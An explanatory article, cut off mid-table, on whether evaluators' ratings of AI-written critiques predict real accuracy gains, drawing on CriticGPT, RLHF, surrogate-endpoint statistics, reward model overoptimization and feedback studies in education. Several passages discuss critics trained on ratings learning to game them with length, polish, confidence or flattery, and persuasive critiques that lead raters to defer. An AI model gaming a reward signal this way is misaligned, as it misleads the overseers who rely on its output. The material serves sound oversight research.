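# Perceived and Actual Usefulness of AI-Written Feedback to Evaluators

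## What it means for feedback to help an evaluator

An evaluator is a person who judges the quality or correctness of a piece of work, such as an examiner marking an essay, an engineer reviewing code, a fact-checker, or a rater whom an AI company pays to grade its models' answers. Language models can now help evaluators by writing critiques, which point out possible faults in the work. Researchers call such a model a critic. Evaluators can easily say how helpful they found a critique, but it is harder to find out whether it improved their judgment. The two may differ, which matters when training critics on helpfulness ratings.

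*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a task to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", and a rater in a hurry might well have accepted it. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, flagged the check as insecure because an attacker could use a folder with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). The objection is sound, since "/safedir-old/passwords" also begins with "/safedir". Its suggested fix, a different function for comparing paths, stops the lookalike folder but does not, on its own, stop the symbolic link. A rater who reads this critique learns of a real flaw and a partial fix, but still has to judge the code.

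### Why the accuracy of raters matters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a chatbot's answers. Developers use those ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes raters choosing between two answers on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers often reduce these ratings to which answer won before they train the reward model. Companies also use such choices to compare models with one another. The exact mix of human and AI labels used to train the newest models is unknown.

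A rater who approves the "/safedir" code therefore misjudges one function and also adds a small piece of evidence to the reward model's training data that code of this kind is good. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable ratings can reward answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", because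 "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of cases.

Showing the rater a critique is among the simplest of these methods. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, illustrate its appeal with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but they could quickly decide whether a few lines singled out by a critic contain a flaw. The argument assumes that people can tell a good objection from a bad one. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater whom the AI "spoon-feeds" with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would leave little point in having the rater.

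### Feedback on the work and feedback on the evaluator

"Feedback to evaluators" can mean a critique of the work they are evaluating or feedback on their own judging. An exam board gives the second kind when it tells an examiner that last month's marks were too lenient, as does an editor who tells a reviewer that a report is vague. A finding about one kind may not hold for the other.

A very small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), tried both, using reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Four people who read an AI-written critique of the submission gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Separately, an AI checked the original reviewers' written reports for superficial, inaccurate or misguided comments, and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from their text. The four people who read the same critique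 may have nearly agreed because it showed them the same real faults, or because it anchored them to the same number. The ratings alone don't show which, because the study had no correct answer to compare them with.

Feedback also helps evaluators at different times. A critique of the work being evaluated can change the verdict on that work. Feedback on last month's marks comes too late to change them, so a test of its usefulness has to look at how the examiner marks new scripts. Feedback on a draft review falls between the two, since the reviewer has already written the draft but can still revise it.

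### Four measures of help

When people report that feedback "helped", their evidence may be a helpfulness rating, signs that the recipient acted on the feedback, a more accurate current judgment, or better unaided judgment by the recipient later. Any of these can improve without the others improving.

Perceived usefulness is how helpful people say the feedback is, usually on a numbered scale. Studies measure it with different questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, asked participants how much the AI's explanations had helped them judge the system's reliability. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. A participant could honestly answer either question favorably and still give the wrong verdict.

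It also matters who does the rating. The recipient of the "/safedir" critique needs it because they don't know whether the code is safe, but a third party may know. To train CriticGPT, OpenAI asked trainers to plant bugs in code and then compare several critiques of it, so they could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug. Such ratings are decent evidence of whether a critique is true, but they don't show what someone who didn't already know the answer would have done after reading it.

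Uptake is whether the recipient acts on the feedback, for better or worse. A common way to measure it is to ask the person for a verdict, show them the AI's, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible results when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right: a person who was right either keeps their answer or switches to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong either switches to the correct answer or stays wrong. If the two agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. People may also anchor on their first answer, and in much real work nobody asks for one.

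Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was .425, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

For an evaluator, actual usefulness is the change in accuracy, against ground truth, that the feedback causes. High uptake does not guarantee it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time. If they follow it exactly when it is right, they score 100%. If every recommendation they override was correct, they score 40%. People who cannot tell good advice from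 bad should score 58% on average, with 49 points from following correct advice and 9 from overriding wrong advice. If these same people started following the AI every time, their accuracy would rise 12 points to 70%, even though they would be no better at spotting its errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. The researchers had built the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The display made participants more likely to follow the AI but did not help them find its errors.

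An evaluator's later unaided judgment has to be tested separately. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over four weeks whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. After each session they judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any AI use, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, which could be due to chance. Tiredness or short-lived dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the larger drop, but the study can't confirm this because every participant used the chatbot, leaving no comparison group. Still, the results make a lasting gain in skill unlikely.

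### The change in accuracy as a sum of two parts

Overall accuracy is an average over cases in which the AI is right and cases in which it is wrong. The change that feedback causes splits the same way:

change in accuracy = q × (gain when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Here q is the share of cases in which the AI is right. Each change is the difference in accuracy between evaluators with the feedback and evaluators without it, on the same kind of case. The overall effect depends heavily on q. In an invented example, critiques raise accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lower it by 30 when the AI is wrong.

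| Cases | Accuracy without critiques | Accuracy with critiques | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| AI wrong | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| All cases, q = 0.8 | 76% | 78% | +2 |
| All cases, q = 0.7 | 74% | 72% | −2 |

At q = 0.8 the sum is 8 − 6, so the critic helps, and at q = 0.7 it is 7 − 9, so the critic harms. The break-even point is 0.75. The evaluators' reactions to right critiques and to wrong ones are the same in both cases, and only q differs. Even within one job, q can vary a great deal. The fact-checking AI that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of all test sentences but on only 60.5% of those where its confidence was low. With the invented reactions above, critiques would add about 5 points on the full set and subtract about 6 on the low-confidence part, which a company has the most reason to send to human raters.

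The two failures of reliance correspond to the two parts of the sum. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. The table shows this as the fall from 60% to 30%. Under-reliance means failing to follow the AI when it is right. Evaluators in the table could have gained 20 points in those cases but gained only 10, and under-reliance accounts for the other 10. Both terms describe what people do rather than how much they trust the AI, since someone may distrust an AI and follow it anyway for lack of time.

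Studies do not all measure over-reliance and under-reliance the same way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It defines over-reliance as the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as the rate at which they do not switch when it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues instead compare totals, and define over-reliance as following the AI more often than it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the definitions still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not apply to professional examiners or engineers.

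Reporting results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong is still useful. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two forms of AI help for people reporting illegal online content, who had to pick the legal provision that applied. They received either a conventional AI explanation or "evaluative AI", which lays out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was right, accuracy was 86.7% with the conventional explanation and 82.0% with evaluative AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, evaluative AI significantly reduced the loss in accuracy. If the 4.7-point gap is real, the conventional explanation would be the better choice when the AI is reliable enough, but a single overall score would not show why.

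The formula only combines the two changes and cannot predict how people will behave with a different critic. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly over-relied on highly reliable automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. The two changes may therefore shift with q, so values measured at one level of AI accuracy cannot safely be applied to another. An experiment in which the AI never errs also cannot measure the second change. Rani and colleagues tested their system on 55 news items beforehand and discarded the six that it misclassified, so their gain of 21 points is close to a pure "AI right" figure.

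Critiques are harder to classify as right or wrong than yes-or-no recommendations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct. For example, the "/safedir" critique is right for a rater who only has to mark the code as safe or unsafe, since it leads to the correct verdict. But an engineer who adopted the recommended function and changed nothing else would still have a security flaw in the program. A critique that lists three trivial complaints and misses the serious bug can also mislead. Before anyone can estimate q, they have to decide which judgment the critique was supposed to improve.

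## When a helpfulness rating can stand in for accuracy: the theory

Once a company has decided which judgment its critiques should improve, it can compare evaluators' accuracy with and without the critiques. This requires work with known right answers and a second group of evaluators who see no critiques. Asking evaluators how helpful a critique was takes a few seconds, so companies are tempted to use that rating instead. Statisticians have worked out, mostly for drug trials, when one measure can safely substitute for another.

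In psychological testing, criterion validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is supposed to track, called the criterion. A hiring test has criterion validity if people who score well go on to do the job well. For a helpfulness rating given to an evaluator's critique, the criterion is the gain in the evaluator's accuracy. The usual measure is a correlation, written ρ (rho), which runs from −1 to 1. A high correlation is enough for prediction, but it does not show that a change that raises the score will also improve the outcome.

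### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Patients with an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe two drugs that suppress irregular beats. Over 250,000 Americans a year were prescribed them. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that a trial of about 2,000 patients later compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they tripled the death rate, probably through some other effect on the body. In the preliminary results, announced in 1989, patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

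Another of their examples is closer to the problem with ratings. Hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, is often low in people with kidney failure. In a trial of 1,233 such patients, each 10-point rise in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug Epogen raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Patients with higher hematocrit did better in both the high-dose and standard-dose groups, so checking the correlation in either group would not have revealed the problem. The high dose also made blood clots more likely, and hematocrit does not measure clotting.

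The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate would need to avoid such surprises. It should, in his words as quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". His main criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their outcome. With Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and T for the treatment:

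P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For critiques, this means that evaluators who gave the same rating, say 5 out of 7, should be equally accurate whichever critic wrote the critique. If they are more accurate with one critic than with another, the critics differ in a way that affects accuracy but isn't reflected in the rating.

Few measures could pass this test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the standard as "very high, and probably unrealistic", and the trial guidelines in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* treat it as important in concept but of limited practical use. A more practical approach is to gather many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. Blood pressure did well when researchers checked it this way for each class of drug, using trials with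 about 500,000 patients in total. But Fleming and Powers report that effects on blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly. Similarly, a rating that tracks accuracy when engineers review code may not track it when fact-checkers judge news, or when the feedback comes from a different kind of critic.

### Correlation across people and across critics

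In the hematocrit trial, the relationship was positive across patients but negative across treatments, and the same can happen with ratings. In this invented example, three evaluators use a terse critic and three others use a fluent one.

| Critic | Ratings out of 7 | Accuracy of the same evaluators | Average rating | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3, 4, 5 | 70%, 75%, 80% | 4 | 75% |
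| Fluent | 5, 6, 7 | 60%, 65%, 70% | 6 | 65% |

Within each group, ratings predict accuracy perfectly, perhaps because careful readers both get more out of a critique and appreciate it more. But a company that switched to the fluent critic because of its higher ratings would lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. The ratings fail Prentice's criterion, since evaluators who gave a 5 were 80% accurate with the terse critic and 60% accurate with the fluent one. Pooling all six people gives a correlation of −0.2, which doesn't describe well either the relationship within each group or the one between the critics.

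So a correlation across evaluators does not show that better-rated critics make people more accurate. To show that, researchers have to compare several critics and check whether those with higher average ratings also produce larger gains. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that the two kinds of evidence are logically independent. The paper is about software teams that score a change to an AI product with a cheap automated test and want to know whether users will benefit. Prentice's criterion can hold exactly within every experiment even when the effect on the test gives no information about the effect on users, and it can fail in every experiment even when the two effects always match.

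His real-world test used 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Improvements in that rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after a correction for noise. Both measures were fairly precise, so noise is unlikely to be hiding a strong link. A headline's clarity is different from its effect on clicks, just as the clarity of a critique is different from the correctness of a verdict.

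Pooling very different critics can also produce a correlation between ratings and accuracy that doesn't help in choosing between similar critics. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change in which test and outcome are unrelated within each class, but have a squared correlation of 0.81 when he pools the classes. A company could make this mistake by comparing critics from several model generations. The newest critic might be both more polished and more often right, so ratings would appear to predict accuracy, but they might not help the company choose between two versions of that critic.

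### Why recipients find usefulness hard to judge

Evaluators who read a critique don't know how they would have judged without it. They also don't know which verdict is right, or they would need little help. Someone who could immediately see that the "/safedir" objection was sound would probably have noticed the flaw anyway. So the people whom critiques could help most are often the least able to rate them accurately.

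This argument has limits, because confirming a fault can be much easier than finding it. A rater who would never have thought of a folder called "/safedir-old" can understand the problem as soon as a critique names it. Ratings should be more trustworthy for objections like this than for, say, a complaint that a paper used the wrong statistical model, which takes expertise to check.

Raters who can't check a critique's substance can still see how long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with what they already thought. They can also see whether it is specific, but a critic can cite an exact line number even if that line has no fault.

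Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, measured how a review's length affected its rating at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by pasting in the paper's abstract and repeating the summary. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the individual criteria, padding most affected ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

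Agreement also affected the ratings. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, after adjusting for the reviews' length and quality. Authors have a stake in the outcome, so the effect is probably smaller for hired raters, but it may not disappear. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which chatbot answer people preferred. Raters rely more on such cues when they rush. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform where people compare chatbots, cautions that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

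Each of these cues has some value. A review may be long because the reviewer found a lot to say, and Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which journal articles that received longer reviews were later cited more. Length can therefore predict quality among reviews that people write in the ordinary way. It stops predicting quality when reviews are padded, because padding adds length for reasons unrelated to quality.

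### What selection by rating can gain

Suppose a critic writes n critiques of the same piece of work, people rate them all, and the evaluator sees only the one with the highest rating. A simple model treats ratings and true usefulness as jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average usefulness changes in a straight line with the rating. If a critique's rating is r standard deviations above average, its expected usefulness is ρ × r standard deviations above average. The gain from choosing the top-rated critique is therefore

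expected gain = ρ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula, which for the largest draw becomes

m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The integral covers every way one draw can land at x while the other n − 1 fall below it. For 16 critiques, m is about 1.77.

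| Correlation ρ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of usefulness, so their practical size depends on how much critiques differ. If one standard deviation equals 10 points of accuracy, choosing the highest-rated critique with ρ = 0.3 and n = 16 gains about 5 points. If all the critiques are about equally useful, even perfect ratings add little. A weak positive correlation still helps, but if the correlation is negative, choosing by rating lowers accuracy more as the number of candidates grows.

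The gain is also relative to the critic's average critique, which may be worse than no critique. If the average critique lowers accuracy by 8 points, a gain of 5 leaves evaluators 3 points less accurate than if they had worked alone. Ratings that only compare critiques with one another cannot show this loss.

### Disagreement among raters

Raters often disagree about the same critique. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects consistent differences between critiques rather than noise, and researchers can estimate it from the correlation between two raters' scores. Since noise cannot predict usefulness, reliability sets a ceiling:

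ρ ≤ √reliability

With a reliability of 0.3, ρ can be at most about 0.55. Choosing the best of 16 critiques would then gain at most 0.97 standard deviations, even if everything the raters agreed on reflected true usefulness. In the NeurIPS study, two people who rated the same review disagreed about its quality 28% to 32% of the time, roughly as often as reviewers disagree about papers. These disagreement rates are not reliabilities, so they can't be used in the formula. OpenAI's raters also disagreed about CriticGPT's critiques.

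Averaging several ratings raises the cap on ρ. With k raters, each with reliability r, the reliability of the average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For five raters, each with a reliability of 0.3, the average has a reliability of 0.68, which raises the cap to 0.83. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from rater to rater. If all the raters like padding, they will agree and reliability will be high, while the ratings may still be a poor measure of usefulness.

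A small shared bias can even reverse a comparison. Schultzberg gives an example in which an AI judge recognizes 90% of good outputs from the old version of a product but only 87% from the new one. The new version is really 2 points better, yet it appears 0.25 points worse. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The same algebra applies to human raters who are slightly less likely to recognize a good critique when it is written bluntly.

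Noise also makes past studies harder to interpret, because accuracy gains are hard to measure too. Schultzberg shows that the observed squared correlation is the true one multiplied by the reliabilities of both measures. If the true value is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the ratings and 0.5 for the accuracy test, the observed value is only 0.24. A weak correlation between ratings and accuracy may therefore reflect a small accuracy test rather than bad ratings. A company that uses ratings to select critiques should correct for noise in the accuracy test but not in the ratings, since it will keep choosing with equally noisy ratings. In the example, this correction gives a squared correlation of 0.48, or a ρ of about 0.69.

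### Why training can do worse than selection

Selecting critiques by their rating chooses among those the critic already writes, while training on the rating changes what the critic writes. Training tends to favor the easiest ways to raise the rating, and a model can usually add length or a confident tone more easily than it can learn to find subtler bugs.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a critique's rating equals its substance plus its polish, and its usefulness equals its substance minus 0.2 times its polish, because polish sometimes persuades evaluators to accept wrong objections. If substance and polish vary equally and independently among the critic's existing critiques, ρ is about 0.55, and choosing the highest-rated of 16 raises usefulness by almost one standard deviation. Now suppose that training on these ratings adds ten units of polish for every unit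 of substance. For each unit of substance added, the rating rises by 11 and usefulness falls by 1, so training makes the critic worse even though the same ratings worked well for selection.

Researchers call this over-optimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The classic measurement, now four years old, is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they wanted, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers. The gold score rose at first and later fell,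 even as the score from the smaller model kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the gold score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell off more slowly.

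Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Under the noise they consider, the gold score rises more slowly than the smaller model predicts but never drops, just as ρ × m(n) keeps growing with n when ρ is positive. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Since the fall also appeared with best-of-n, the selection arithmetic overestimates the benefit of selection when n is very large.

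The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured only the gap between a reward model and its labels. It left out the gap between labels and what people really want, which matters most for critics and which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. A critic trained on helpfulness ratings faces both gaps, because the reward model may predict the ratings poorly and the ratings may be a poor measure of accuracy.

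More data can narrow the first gap, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. The pattern largely held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, but this noise was random and favored no style of answer. If raters like padding, collecting more of their ratings would not teach the reward model that padding is useless.

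Reward models can also add their own biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they favored vague answers and jargon far more than human raters did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization even when models were trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

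The same study found that correcting ratings for length did not reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* offers a possible reason. When several cues each carry some information about quality, penalizing one can shift the training pressure onto the others, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. That could leave an evaluator worse off, since a long critique wastes time but a confident wrong one can change the verdict. Shortening all critiques can also remove useful content.

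### When ratings are a reasonable choice

Ratings cost little, and people can give them even when nobody has a right answer, such as for comments on an essay or a research plan. In those cases a company can't train on accuracy, and choosing by a rating that has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy is much better than choosing at random.

Ratings are most trustworthy when the raters have a reference answer, as OpenAI's trainers did for the bugs they had planted. Goldberg and colleagues cite a similar test from medical publishing, in which researchers sent out a made-up manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews that came back. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each review reported. Raters who have the answer rely much less on surface cues, but their ratings still don't show how an evaluator without it would react.

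A company can also use ratings for most of its data and check them against accuracy on a small sample. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this approach on chatbot answers, using cheap scores from an AI judge as the ratings and a more expensive, trusted score as the measure of accuracy. They used the trusted score on 5% of the data to learn how to convert cheap scores into trusted ones. This method ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time, at one-fourteenth of the cost. They also tested whether the conversion held for each model, and the test flagged one built to exploit the judge. For critics, the trusted score would be the change in evaluators' accuracy on work with known answers, and the company would need to test the conversion for each new critic.

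The checks have to continue after a company starts to rely on ratings. If it adopts every critic that scores well and runs accuracy tests only on doubtful ones, it will have no accuracy data on the critics it uses, and the link between ratings and accuracy could weaken without anyone noticing. To avoid this problem, Schultzberg proposes that software teams randomly pick some of the changes they would have approved anyway and run the full experiment on those too.

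## Learners' ratings of feedback and their later performance

Education researchers compared students' opinions of feedback with its effects long before language models could write critiques. Learners use feedback to improve their own work and evaluators use it to judge someone else's, but both have to decide whether a comment is right, and both may value a comment that doesn't help them.

Feedback can even make people perform worse. The psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi showed this in 1996 in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis that combined 607 effects from earlier studies, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But more than a third of the effects were negative, and Kluger and DeNisi called feedback a "double-edged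 sword" in *Feedback Interventions*, a later summary of the work. Neither sampling error nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain the negative effects.

The meta-analysis doesn't show whether people notice when feedback harms them. If they do, harmful feedback should get low ratings. To test this, researchers need ratings and performance data from the same people.

### An experiment with planted errors

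In *Peer feedback content and sender's competence level in academic writing revision tasks*, Strijbos, Narciss and Dünnebier (2010) measured how 89 graduate students in Dresden rated feedback and how they performed afterwards. The students revised texts that contained deliberate faults, such as very long sentences and unexplained technical terms. For each fault they noticed, they marked the passage, named the rule of clear writing it broke and proposed a correction. This task is closer to evaluation than most classroom tasks because the students looked for known errors in texts they had not written.

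All the students worked on three texts, for about half an hour each. The first had 13 errors and measured their starting skill. The second had 24 errors and was presented as another student's work. Four groups also read feedback that this fictional student had received from a fictional classmate, while a control group got the text without feedback. The third had 29 errors and came without feedback for any group, so it tested what the students could now do alone.

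The researchers varied how detailed the feedback was. The concise version contained only general verdicts, for example that the text was "rather long and long-winded". The elaborated version included quotes of wordy phrases and comments that one part was nearly superfluous and the examples were too extensive. The researchers also told students that the classmate who wrote the feedback had done either well or badly in writing so far.

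Students then rated how fair, useful and acceptable they would find the feedback if they had received it themselves. They barely distinguished between these qualities, so the researchers merged the ratings into one score for perceived adequacy, from 0 to 10. The researchers measured performance as correct revisions per minute.

| Feedback | Perceived adequacy | Correct revisions per minute, second text | Correct revisions per minute, third text |
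|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated, strong classmate | 6.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Elaborated, weak classmate | 5.37 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Concise, strong classmate | 5.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Concise, weak classmate | 4.06 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| None | not asked | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Students rated elaborated feedback from a "strong" classmate highest, but those who read it did worst on the third text. On the second text, students with concise feedback did significantly better than students with elaborated feedback. On the third, students who had read feedback from a "weak" classmate did significantly better than those who had read it from a "strong" one. The feedback groups did not outperform the control group, which received no feedback, although the researchers had expected them to.

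Scoring by the minute may exaggerate these differences. Elaborated feedback takes longer to read, and the time on the second text included answering questions about the feedback, which the control group didn't have to do. But the group with elaborated feedback from a strong classmate also corrected fewer errors in total on that text, averaging 3.7 compared with the control group's 6.2. On the third text, the group that had read elaborated feedback from a weak classmate corrected about as many errors as the control group and scored high because it worked quickly.

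Strijbos and colleagues suggest that students who received detailed comments from a strong classmate relied on those comments and searched less for errors themselves. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, even error-free feedback can lower accuracy, because readers given a list of faults may stop looking for others.

Individual students' ratings of the feedback did not correlate with their performance on any of the three texts. With 71 students rating feedback, the study could have detected a strong correlation but might easily have missed one of 0.2. Students with less prior knowledge, measured by how many rules of clear writing they could name at the start, judged the feedback more adequate (r = −0.37). When the researchers analyzed each group separately, this correlation appeared only among students who received elaborated feedback from a strong classmate, so in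 that group the more satisfied students tended to be less equipped to check the feedback.

The experiment's main weakness is that students only imagined receiving the feedback. People whose own essays are criticized may be more defensive, or may read more carefully. However, Strijbos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reacted to scenarios much as they did to real situations. The researchers also gave every group the rules of clear writing before the second text. With those rules, students may hardly have needed the feedback, which could explain both why it didn't help and why their opinions of it didn't predict their performance.

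Berndt, Strijbos and Fischer (2017), in *Effects of written peer-feedback content and sender's competence*, reused much of the material with 45 psychology students and recorded their eye movements as they read. Attributing the same feedback to a strong rather than a weak classmate raised its perceived adequacy from 4.49 to 6.35. Neither the label nor the amount of detail had a detectable effect on how well students revised the text or how much of the feedback they remembered, so the earlier reversal did not reappear. However, each of the four groups had only 10 to 12 students, so the study could have detected only large effects.

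The eye-tracking results also cast doubt on reading time as a sign of benefit. Among students who received the same kind of feedback, those who looked at it longer tended to revise less well (correlations of about −0.5). Berndt and colleagues note that students may look longer because they are thinking deeply or because they are struggling to understand. Slow readers may also write slowly, which would lower their scores because this study, too, measured corrections per minute.

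### Students revising their own essays

Huisman, Saab and colleagues (2018), in *Peer Feedback on academic writing*, studied real rather than imagined feedback. In a Dutch undergraduate course, 83 students wrote a draft essay that they could revise before the final deadline. The researchers had 46 of them comment on another student's draft and the other 37 receive comments. After handing in the final version, the receivers rated how adequate the comments had been and how willing the comments had made them to improve their work.

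Students who received more explanations rated the feedback as more adequate and said they were more willing to act on it. But neither rating significantly predicted how much their grades rose between draft and final version. Perceived adequacy had a small positive coefficient, and willingness to improve had a larger negative one (β = −0.45, p = 0.088). The regression included 37 students and two closely related ratings, so these estimates are too unstable to show even the direction of a relationship.

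The ratings may have had little to predict, because the comments may have done little to raise grades. Grades rose by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale for students who received feedback and by 0.45 points for students who only gave it. The study had no group that neither gave nor received feedback, so it can't show how much students would have improved by just rereading their drafts.

Huisman and colleagues also describe an online peer-assessment study by Kaufman and Schunn (2011), in which students' opinions of the feedback were unrelated to how often they revised their work. According to Berndt and colleagues, the students complained most about fairness, especially about whether their classmates were qualified to judge them.

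### Cases where the preferred feedback helped more

By contrast, Huisman and colleagues report that Van der Pol and colleagues (2008) found students were more inclined to use peer feedback in their revisions when they considered it important. This is evidence about whether students use feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback improved their work, because students can act on bad advice as readily as good.

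*The Effects of Teacher Feedback and Automated Feedback* (Wang and Han, 2022) found that the type of feedback students preferred led to better writing than the other type at first, but worse writing later. The study compared two classes of 35 first-year students in China who were learning English. One class got feedback on an essay from their teacher, and the other got it from Pigaiwang, an automated marking website. The teacher matched the format of the website's comments so that both classes received advice on the same aspects of writing. The students revised that essay and later wrote a new one without feedback.

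| | Teacher feedback | Automated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the study (out of 100) | 66.66 | 67.63 |
| Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.46 |
| Score for the revised essay | 73.47 | 69.83 |
| Score for the later essay | 70.07 | 72.83 |

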